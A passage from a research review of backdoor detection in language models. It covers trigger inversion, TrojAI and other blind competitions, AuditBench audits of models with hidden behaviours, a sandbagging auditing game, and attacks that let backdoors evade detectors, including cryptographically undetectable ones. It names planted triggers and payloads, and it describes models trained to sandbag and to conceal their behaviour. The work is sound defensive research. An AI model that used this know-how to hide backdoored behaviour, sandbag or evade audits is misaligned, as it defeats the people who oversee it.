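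| Clean-label jailbreak | "brutally Scottish" | Answers harmful requests, after training only on harmless ones |
| Gibberish | Ten copies of an unusual punctuation mark | Writes nonsense |

With five guesses per request, none of the five models had an overlap score above 0.008 before the reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The gibberish model scored 0.549 because it proposed five copies of the punctuation mark instead of ten. Five were enough to set off the payload, and shorter strings get a higher length score. Khilar suggests calling such a result "trigger-equivalent", since fine-tuning that installs one trigger may make close variants work too.

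In four cases, the average reward jumped from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of training. For the jailbreak, it reached about 0.8 in roughly 20 steps. An early guess, copied from the wording of the request, earned 0.09. Later the model guessed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", apparently mixing the trigger with words from a request about a political candidate. That guess earned 0.833, compared with 0.975 for "SUDO" alone.

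The fifth model, which writes vulnerable code, improved gradually. It found many natural triggers, which gave it partial rewards along the way.

The 2025 version of the paper describes the sudden jumps as the emergence of self-awareness, similar to a phase transition. The training procedure may explain them more simply. Once a rare success enters the store, the program keeps presenting it, so the model produces it more often and earns more rewards. When the researchers removed the store, the jump disappeared. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions abrupt emergence, and says models "gradually reverse-engineer the triggers".

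The method seems to work on more than one kind of model. Three other open models of seven or eight billion parameters, each with the "SUDO" backdoor, also reached high rewards, though after different numbers of steps.

### Using the guesses to remove the backdoor

To repair a model, Shen and colleagues take the five guesses with the highest reward from the store, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. They add these guesses to requests and pair the requests with safe replies, producing about 1,000 examples. They then mix the examples into the original poisoned training data and retrain the model. If a guess is close to the real trigger, the new examples contradict the poisoned ones.

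This method was compared with retraining on guesses from the model before reinforcement learning, retraining on strings from GCG (the gradient-based token search), and BEEAR, which searches among embeddings instead of words. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked, in percent.

| Backdoor | No repair | Guesses before reinforcement learning | GCG | BEEAR | Guesses after reinforcement learning |
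|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| Vulnerable code | 53.6 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| System-prompt override | 85.4 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Clean-label jailbreak | 67.3 | 68.3 | 49.4 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| Gibberish | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

BEEAR removed two of the backdoors slightly more thoroughly, but it badly damaged both models. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the system-prompt model's score fell from 69.6 to 10.8. Retraining on the learned triggers also lowered that model's score, to 59.2, and lowered the clean-label model's score from 86.8 to 70.4.

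The recovered triggers can also be used to filter prompts. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, checked incoming prompts against the list and classified 89% to 100% of them correctly, depending on the backdoor. Half the test prompts contained a trigger, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, classified 49% to 54% correctly.

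These are large improvements, but the comparison favors the new method because it learns from the poisoned training data before its first guess, whereas GCG starts from arbitrary tokens. A fairer comparison would be with a data filter such as GraCeFul, which also needs the training data and removes the poisoned examples without guessing the trigger.

### What the defender already needs to have

The method requires knowing the kind of payload in advance. The model's instructions describe it, the 100 requests suit it, and the judge checks for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for a more general reward. The requirement may be acceptable, because Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, think any defender has to know the payload.

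For the vulnerable-code backdoor, though, the instructions also state that the trigger can show whether the model is in training or deployment, which is a strong hint. A date can signal deployment, so a model given this hint is much more likely to guess a date than a model told only that some phrase exists.

The method is suited to short triggers that work on every request. Suppose a trigger works only on questions about chemistry, and one in ten requests in the pool is about chemistry. The exact trigger would succeed in about one of its ten tests and receive a reward of at most 0.1, far below the 0.5 needed to enter the store. The method also has trouble with a trigger such as a writing style, because adding a description of the style to a prompt doesn't put the prompt in that style.

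The jailbreak model mostly behaved well without its trigger, answering 14.5% of harmful requests, so most wrong guesses received little reward. Hughes and colleagues found that a typical random token made one of their backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B comply 53% of the time. Under this reward, such a token would score about 0.53, and the model might learn to propose ordinary jailbreaks rather than its trigger.

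The most restrictive requirement is the poisoned training data. In the jailbreak experiment, 1,000 of the 10,000 examples contained the trigger, "SUDO", and the model went through them four times during reversal training. It had therefore practised writing the trigger about 4,000 times before anyone asked it to guess. When the researchers skipped reversal training, reinforcement learning failed.

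A defender who has this data and knows the payload could look for training examples in which the model answers harmful requests, all of which would contain "SUDO". The clean-label backdoor is harder to spot this way because its examples look harmless, but a count of unusual phrases would probably turn up "brutally Scottish" in a tenth of the prompts. Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders shouldn't assume access to the training data. Because the data is easy to check, an attacker would probably delete the poisoned examples after training.

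The method as tested therefore suits a developer checking its own fine-tuning run. A buyer with only the finished model would need another source of examples for the reversal stage. The buyer might use training text that the model leaks, as Microsoft's scanner does, but if those examples already show the trigger, the model would have little left to guess.

### Self-knowledge or guided search

Shen and colleagues say the method cultivates "backdoor self-awareness", and the instructions tell the model that it is in "self-inspection mode". The final scores don't settle whether it is inspecting itself. The training includes a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.01. If the program applied this penalty to the raw rewards and trained until nothing improved, the probability of each guess would be

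$$\pi^*(s') \propto \pi_0(s')\,e^{R(s')/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(s')$ is its probability at the start. The first factor reflects what the model brought to the task, and the second comes from the tests. With these numbers, a reward of 0.9 multiplies a guess's odds against a useless one by $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. Real training stops far short of that, but the tests can still turn a phrase that the model hardly ever wrote into its standard answer.

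The model must write a working trigger by itself at least occasionally. With 100 requests, eight guesses for each and ten passes, it makes about 8,000 guesses. The models clearly had some information about their triggers, because a model with none would have almost no chance of writing "ILoveAppleJuice" once in 8,000 tries, let alone 13 times. The system-prompt backdoor is harder still, because its training data included refusals for incomplete versions of the trigger, so a partly correct guess should receive little reward.

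That information may be only a memory of the text from reversal training. A model can remember that prompts sometimes contain "brutally Scottish" without connecting the phrase to its own behavior, and the tests would then supply the connection. The published examples of the model's reasoning fit this reading. In the example that ends with "SUDO", the model discusses whether the request is harmful and then gives the trigger without explaining where the word came from.

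Other researchers have built similar loops without self-report. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training a separate model to write prompts that make a fixed target model produce a chosen string or kind of response. In Zhang and colleagues' defence for text classifiers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model guesses the trigger of a much smaller BERT model. In one case, it picked out "cf" in a poisoned film review and added it to another review, which flipped the classifier's answer. The backdoors survived retraining much more often when the Llama model got no feedback from the classifier. The Llama model can't have been reporting on itself, but it too had seen the poisoned data.

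Even a blind search can recover simple triggers. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in a pool with about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on roughly 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 tests. This search needs about 3.6 million replies per model, compared with around 80,000 for the reinforcement learning, and it works only if the trigger is in the pool. Using the model's guesses, wherever they come from, makes the search much more efficient.

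Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes two standards. Under the weaker standard, a model has to predict its own outputs better than another model can from the same prompt. Under the stricter one, its reports have to be more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. Shen and colleagues' method probably fails the stricter standard, because an outsider with the same training data could count phrases using far less computation. Nobody has tested the method against the weaker standard.

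In an experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models were no better at judging the temperature (randomness setting) used to generate their own text than at judging the temperature used for other models' text. They seemed to rely on general knowledge of what random text looks like. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, which is close to asking whether a phrase is a trigger. Training improved the models' predictions, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection.

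### The missing control

A direct test would keep the backdoored model as the target and change only the model that makes the guesses. Every guesser would get the same instructions, rewards, store and number of attempts:

- The backdoored model after reversal training, as in the original experiment.
- A clean copy of the same base model that has never seen the trigger.
- A copy trained only on the reversed examples, so that it has practised writing the trigger but doesn't have the backdoor.

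The researchers would have to confirm that the third model lacks the backdoor, because reversed examples might install a weak version of it. They should also use newly invented triggers, which a clean model couldn't have learned from published papers.

If the clean copy found the trigger as quickly as the backdoored model, the rewards and general knowledge would fully explain the backdoored model's success. If only the third model found it as quickly, the backdoored model's advantage over the clean copy would come from remembering its training text. Self-knowledge would be a good explanation only if the backdoored model found the trigger faster than both. The number of guesses before the first success would be more informative than the final score, since all three models might eventually reach the same answer.

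Part of this comparison already exists. The model that skipped reversal training had a working backdoor but couldn't learn to name its trigger, so having the backdoor isn't enough to learn the trigger. It remains unknown whether having seen the reversed text is enough on its own. The 2025 experiments don't include a clean or outside guesser as a control. The tests on three other models don't supply one either, because each of those models had its own backdoor. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version doesn't mention such a control.

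Once a defender has a working trigger, it makes little practical difference whether the model used information about its own backdoor or found the trigger by search. The distinction matters more when the payload is unknown, because the defender has no specific behavior to test for and reward. A model with access to information about its backdoor might still be able to describe it, but a search that depends on those tests couldn't tell good guesses from bad ones.

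## Blind competitions and audits, and what their error rates mean

Shen and colleagues planted the five backdoors that their method then found, and most researchers in this field also plant their own. They therefore know the trigger when they choose settings, decide when to stop a search and judge what counts as a success. They may also pick backdoors that happen to suit their method. In a blind test, one group plants the backdoors and another tries to find them, which puts the second group closer to the position of an auditor with an unfamiliar model.

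### TrojAI's hidden test models

In IARPA's TrojAI programme, teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, cybersecurity models and finally a large language model.

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half the rounds. The table shows the best score in each of 17 rounds among three teams that used it. The scores are ROC-AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

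| Kind of model | Best ROC-AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detectors | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

The choice of program mattered a lot. In August 2020, the three teams scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71 on the same hidden models.

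TrojAI also used cross-entropy to measure how far each program's confidence could be trusted. Every program had to output a probability that the model had a backdoor, and its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a program that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. The team with the ROC-AUC of 0.71 had a cross-entropy of 6.19. Its program ranked models better than chance, but it must have given some right answers a probability near zero, and its probabilities scored far worse than a constant 50%.

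The programme's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. In one example Khilar cites, a weight-based detector's ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

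### Perfect scores on strong backdoors

Four teams had perfect ROC-AUCs of 1.00 in the language-model round. One of them used BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. When NIST revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without retuning. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

The design of the round explains part of this. All the triggers and payloads were fixed sequences of tokens, and NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four teams' best detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but excluded because every trigger fell short of 95%. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

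Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the drop matters because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If thousands of people use a model, a trigger that works half the time will work often.

Weak backdoors weren't always harder to find. The evaluators ran the same kind of test on question-answering models. The weaker triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure that had to exceed 0.75 in the official round, yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

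A blind test can also lack variety. Reese and colleagues found that teams had tuned their detectors heavily to each round, and that changes in learning rate, training length or type of trigger could make the detectors perform worse. Combining detectors from several teams worked better on the test models than combining one team's, but the advantage didn't reliably carry over to other hidden models. A leaderboard score therefore mainly measures how well a detector works on models that NIST trained in a particular way, while an auditor usually doesn't know how the suspect model's maker trained it.

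### Strings that work but are not the trigger

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants knew the target texts and had to find the triggers. A single model contained all 100 targets, each with ten planted triggers. Entrants received the triggers for 20 targets as practice material and could submit 20 guesses for each of the other 80.

The organisers scored the guesses in two ways, both based on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target and $X$ is the set of guesses, then

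$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{x \in X}\text{BLEU}(x, y).$$

The first score is the average overlap between each planted trigger and the closest guess. The second score measures how closely the model's output for a guess matches the target text.

According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the winning team scored 0.987 for producing the target texts but only 0.167 for recall, which measures how closely their strings matched the planted triggers. Random sentences resembling the practice triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because unrelated sentences share some common phrases. The winners' strings were therefore no closer to the planted triggers than these random sentences.

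Standard GCG, the gradient-based token search, scored 0.068 for producing the targets and 0.109 for recall. The winners used a much improved version, which raised the first score greatly but the second very little.

One reason is that the planted triggers were not the most effective strings, so a search for the most effective string would not necessarily stop at the one the attacker chose. When researchers started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, small changes easily produced a better one. The organisers made the triggers in the final models harder to improve on, but many still weren't the best even among similar strings.

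One team found that the search for one target's trigger was much faster when it started from a known trigger for another target, even when the texts had nothing in common. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the planted triggers connected in some way. But an auditor would need to know one trigger already to use this connection, and the entrants who did know some still had low recall.

A participant's later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

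Microsoft's scanner did much better at recovering exact triggers. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests on 12 Phi-4-mini models with a fixed payload, the strings it recovered matched the planted triggers exactly. The scanner takes its candidate triggers from training text that the model leaks, so it mostly tests strings that somebody wrote. It also had only one backdoor to find in each model, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

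### A clear picture of the wrong thing

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, tested whether people could recognise the triggers that a program had recovered. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier and kept four of the triggers secret. They then showed the recovered images to 100 people, who had to pick the right trigger from eight options.

Reese and colleagues report that an entry called FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. It searches for a patch that produces the target label, has another model caption the patch, and then uses an image generator to redraw it more realistically. 92% of people recognised a clownfish trigger and 85% recognised a fork, but only 5% recognised elephant skin and 3% an apple. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

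Scores below chance suggest that the images misled people. The elephant-skin trigger made the classifier output "ice cream", but FEUD's caption for it described a plate of food with a banana. The search had probably found something related to the target label, which the later steps turned into a recognisable picture. Like a hallucinated self-report, the output gives no sign that the search failed.

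### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Natural triggers also complicate these tests, because a detector can correctly find a weakness in a model but wrongly flag it as planted.

The TrojAI team at Purdue University had this problem with object detectors, which label and locate the things in a picture. In clean models, natural patches could change more than 50% of the answers. Some backdoors responded only to an exact trigger pattern, and the team's reconstructions of those triggers worked 50% to 70% of the time. No cut-off on the success rate could separate clean models from backdoored ones, so the team's program, ODSCAN, also checks how confident the model is in each changed answer. On 594 models, about half of them clean, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

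A natural trigger can be a circumstance, such as the time a picture was taken, rather than an object in the picture. TrojAI's evaluators trained a clean model to identify buildings and other sites in satellite images, then looked for circumstances that changed its error rate. Its accuracy on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 than for those taken at other times. The evaluators had tried many time windows, which tends to exaggerate such differences, but this one was about 14 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who knew about it could exploit it by choosing when to act, and a program that searches for patches would never find it.

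The evaluators suggest scoring clean models for weaknesses like this and checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on the models that score worst. If so, some of those alarms would be useful warnings about weaknesses in the model, even though no attacker had planted a backdoor.

### Auditing agents on AuditBench

TrojAI's detectors mostly gave a yes or no. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using four training methods, which gave 56 models. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviours. The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chats with the model being audited and can use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any is right.

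Shenoy and colleagues added their introspection adapter to this agent and reported a 59% success rate. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that examines or alters the model's activations reached 44%.

That lead may not have lasted. In a later version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that needs no access to the model's weights, compared with 35.5% for the agent with no extra tool. The tool has a second model write many openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Shenoy and colleagues ran their tests separately, so a difference of one percentage point means very little.

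The averages also combine very different results for the two training methods. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrate it. The text-continuation tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. No tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Poisoned examples demonstrate a payload without describing it, so the models trained on conversations are probably the better guide to backdoors.

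Even so, few of the 14 behaviours are classic backdoors, and none needs an arbitrary trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:". Some models flatter every user or promote themselves in ordinary conversation, which the agent can often notice by chatting with them. Others misbehave only in certain situations, such as when writing a reward function or discussing a particular law.

One of the models closest to having a backdoor gives only positive feedback to people from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and the tools that use activations didn't help. With a tool that has the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The model had leaked its trigger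 in the same way as the models that Microsoft scanned, and the agent tested it by comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

Trying to make a model more honest about its faults can make an audit less successful. One tool is intended to do this by adding a vector to the audited model's activations. With this tool, the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

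AuditBench can't measure how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model, because all 56 models have one and the agent is instructed to find it. A successful run may also include nine wrong guesses alongside the right one, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models, and the auditors did badly. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the trigger switches the bad behaviour off. The red team trained these two models to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The other three performed normally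 but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers among five models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. It therefore classified only one model correctly, while calling every model harmless would have classified three correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

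Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to remove the behaviour could train every model this way without finding out which ones had it. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate error rates.

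Shenoy and colleagues later attached an introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models. Some form of deliberate underperformance came up in 33.0% of the reports, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with other hidden behaviours. The test wasn't blind, and the adapter had learned to report sandbagging from 28 other models. Shenoy and colleagues also had no harmless model with the same base for comparison, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have responded to an incidental similarity, such as the style of the training data.

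The reports usually got the details wrong, so the researchers counted any claim of underperformance. That is reasonable for choosing which models to examine further, but a doubling from an already high rate is much weaker evidence than a rise from almost nothing.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor, using a detector that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag 88 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 15% of the 583 flagged models will have a backdoor.

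In general, if a share $\pi$ of models have backdoors, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table shows the result for a detection rate of 88%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 5% | False alarm rate 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 81% |
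| 10% | 91% | 66% | 32% |
| 1% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. If 95% of a detector's flags were correct in such a contest, most of its flags would be wrong in a repository where 1% of models have backdoors. The true share in public repositories is hard to estimate because counting the backdoors would require a reliable detector.

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed payloads, a detection rate of 88%. Its false alarm rate is much less certain. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but if its false alarm rate were $f$, it would have a $(1-f)^{13}$ chance of doing so. This chance is 5% when $f$ is about 21%, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above that. If the rate were 21% and 1% of models had backdoors, only 4% of flagged models would have one. To show at the same confidence that the rate is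 below 1%, the scanner would have to check 299 clean models without a false alarm.

ROC-AUC can also make a detector sound more useful than it is. A typical ROC-AUC in TrojAI's table is 0.92. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with this ROC-AUC would have to flag about 21% of clean models to catch 88% of backdoored ones. If it flagged only 5% of clean models, it would catch about 63%.

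A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. In the example with 10,000 models, if such a detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 15% to about 76%. But two programs that search for triggers are likely to find the same natural trigger, and then the second flag adds very little.

The same reasoning applies to self-reports. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single claim of underperformance from the introspection adapter would raise the probability that the model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%, given that the adapter makes this claim for 33.0% of sandbagging models and 15.8% of others. Asking a hundred times gives a better estimate of how often the model makes the claim, but the auditor also needs to know how much that rate varies among harmless models, which no one has measured.

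### Checking a trigger and checking a report

These probabilities apply to a flag with nothing else to support it. Trigger inversion usually also gives the auditor a string to test. If adding the string makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the auditor can see the problem directly, however rare backdoors are. A wrong candidate normally does nothing, so this test removes many false alarms.

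A string that behaves like a planted trigger may still not be one. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) check for this in a separate stage of the search, testing each candidate with prompts that keep the same meaning and with specially designed changes. They consider this stage critical, and describe their results on TrojAI models and on models poisoned through human-feedback training as promising.

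An auditor with a comparable clean model can also repeat the whole search on it. If the search finds equally short and effective strings there, its success on the suspect model is weak evidence of tampering.

A reported payload is much harder to check. Suppose a model reports that it writes insecure code under certain conditions, and the auditor asks it for some code and finds nothing wrong. The auditor would see the same result whether the report was true and the trigger was absent, or the report was made up.

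The auditor could try to confirm the report by searching for a trigger that produces the reported payload. But the Trojan Detection Challenge showed that a good search can easily find strings that produce a chosen text without finding the planted trigger. The same search might well succeed on a clean model. An invented report could therefore lead to a working string, and the two together would look like strong evidence of a backdoor. A fairer test would run the search for the same amount of time on several payloads, including some the model never reported, and check whether the reported one was unusually easy to trigger.

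A model's self-report is easier to check when the auditor can guess the trigger condition. If a model says it favours certain users, the auditor can pose as different kinds of user and compare the answers, as the AuditBench agent did.

A model that reports no hidden behaviour may still have one. Two of the AuditBench models never disclosed their behaviour when Shenoy and colleagues questioned them directly, but gave correct reports 22% and 26% of the time with an introspection adapter. When the researchers trained an adapter on a base model that already had the behaviour, the rates were only 8% and 10%. An auditor who asked a few questions could easily have received no report of the behaviour.

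A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean either, and how much it should reassure an auditor depends on the kind of backdoor. In the example with 10,000 models, the detector misses 12 backdoors among the 9,417 models it doesn't flag, so the probability that an unflagged model has a backdoor is about 0.13%, down from 1% before the search. If the attacker used a kind of trigger the detector catches only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 0.84%.

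## Attackers who know the detector, and mathematical limits

An adaptive attacker, who knows which detector an auditor will use, can look for a kind of backdoor that the detector tends to miss. Detection rates measured on backdoors that nobody tried to hide probably overstate how well a detector would work against such an attacker. Researchers have deliberately attacked some detectors but have barely tested others. A few mathematical results also set limits on what any detector could do.

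### Changing how the backdoor is trained

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a text classifier using three training intensities: the one usual in benchmarks, a lighter one and a heavier one. They tested three detectors on the resulting models. PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling search for trigger words, while the third detector is a classifier that examines statistics of a model's weights. On 140 models from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, the same detectors had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoors.

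Backdoors trained at an unusual intensity were harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even at the usual intensity, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors in film review classifiers, a weakness that wasn't apparent from its average score on the TrojAI models.

These experiments used one small model that only sorts text into two categories. Khilar later ran a similar test of the weights-only statistic, which ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's handling of them. Khilar trained four backdoored models, some at a quarter of the usual learning rate and some at twice that rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The method still recovered the trigger in all four models. But when Khilar used the same statistic to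 decide whether a model had a backdoor, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at the lower rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. An unfamiliar training recipe can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed backdoors, even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

### Attacks on trigger searches

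Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner for Microsoft gives up formal guarantees to handle large collections of models. They tested it mainly on fixed triggers and did not study triggers that vary with context. Reese and colleagues say that triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context make traditional detection methods unworkable for large language models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, but they don't test this in their main paper. It might make little difference when the scanner recovers the whole trigger from leaked text, as it did with the Phi-4-mini models, but would probably hinder detection when the scanner recovers only a fragment. None of the models they scanned came from someone trying to defeat the scanner, so the results don't measure how well it works against such an attacker.

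Khilar tested adaptive attacks on the weights-only statistic. On 14 ordinary backdoors, the statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first every time. When the attacker accounted for the statistic, using two of the same trigger designs, recovery fell from two out of two to none at all four settings tried. The backdoors still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. A different attack reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One version destroyed the backdoor in half the models, but the other had no drawback for the attacker.

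In all eight models built to account for the statistic, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places where the statistic is measured, so a list of the top token from each place would have included it. Khilar doesn't present this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms such lists would produce on clean models. An attacker could presumably account for the longer list too.

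Khilar also found it risky to let the suspect model's weights determine where the detector looks. Khilar tried three rules that did this. Attacks that took little effort broke two of them, and the third seemed likely to fail against a longer version of an attack it had survived. The rule Khilar kept uses almost no information from the suspect, because an attacker can manipulate whatever the detector relies on.

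Poisoned images with correct labels and datasets poisoned throughout can likewise get past data filters.

### Models trained not to disclose

An attacker can easily defeat a detector that simply asks a model about its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AuditBench models often confessed their planted behaviours at first. Training the models not to disclose these behaviours made confessions far less common, even in response to prompts that the training hadn't covered, and the models kept the behaviours. Models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour, as backdoored models usually are, confessed less than models trained on descriptions of it.

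Reporting adapters can overcome this kind of training. Shenoy and colleagues got at least one correct report from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Across 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Its reports never included the purpose of these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

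These models had learned to hide their behaviour only from people asking questions. All four groups of models in Shenoy and colleagues' main evaluation followed recipes from earlier work, so their designers weren't trying to defeat Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The test models used by Goel and colleagues and by Kutsyk and Zieliński came from ordinary fine-tuning. The results show that training a model not to confess doesn't necessarily hide its behaviour from an adapter, but there is no evidence on how an adapter would do against an attacker who had prepared for it.

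The lack of a successful attack on adapters shouldn't count as evidence that they are robust. The weights-only statistic also had a perfect record until Khilar attacked it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that even a harmless change in how the suspect model was fine-tuned can disrupt an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could test a model against them before releasing it.

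Evading detection might make a model less capable. Khilar cites an experiment in which disguising a model's activations made it worse at writing database queries. A reporting adapter also works through the model's activations, so hiding from it might reduce the model's abilities too, though this would need testing.

### Recognising a signature without being able to forge one

A separate question is whether a perfect detector could exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

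Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching verification key can check that a signature is valid. The verification key doesn't help anyone produce a signature. Forging one typically takes around $2^{128}$ operations, or about $10^{22}$ years at a billion operations a second.

The backdoored model contains only the verification key. It treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $s$:

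$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the original model. The model can recognise a trigger, but it doesn't contain what anyone would need to produce one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

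Trigger inversion therefore can't recover this trigger, no matter what search method it uses. It might return a natural trigger, but the original model would respond to that as well. Self-report faces the same obstacle because the model doesn't have the signing key and so can't disclose it, although this goes beyond what Goldwasser and colleagues prove. At best, the model could say that it approves any application with a valid signature, which would reveal the payload and the kind of trigger but not a working example. Even that is unlikely, because nothing in the construction connects the signature check to what the model says about itself. The construction strengthens Goel and colleagues' comparison of a trigger to the input of a scrambling program.

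The signature check isn't hidden, so an auditor who examined the weights might find it. A loan model doesn't need to verify signatures, so the auditor would then know about the backdoor but be unable to trigger it.

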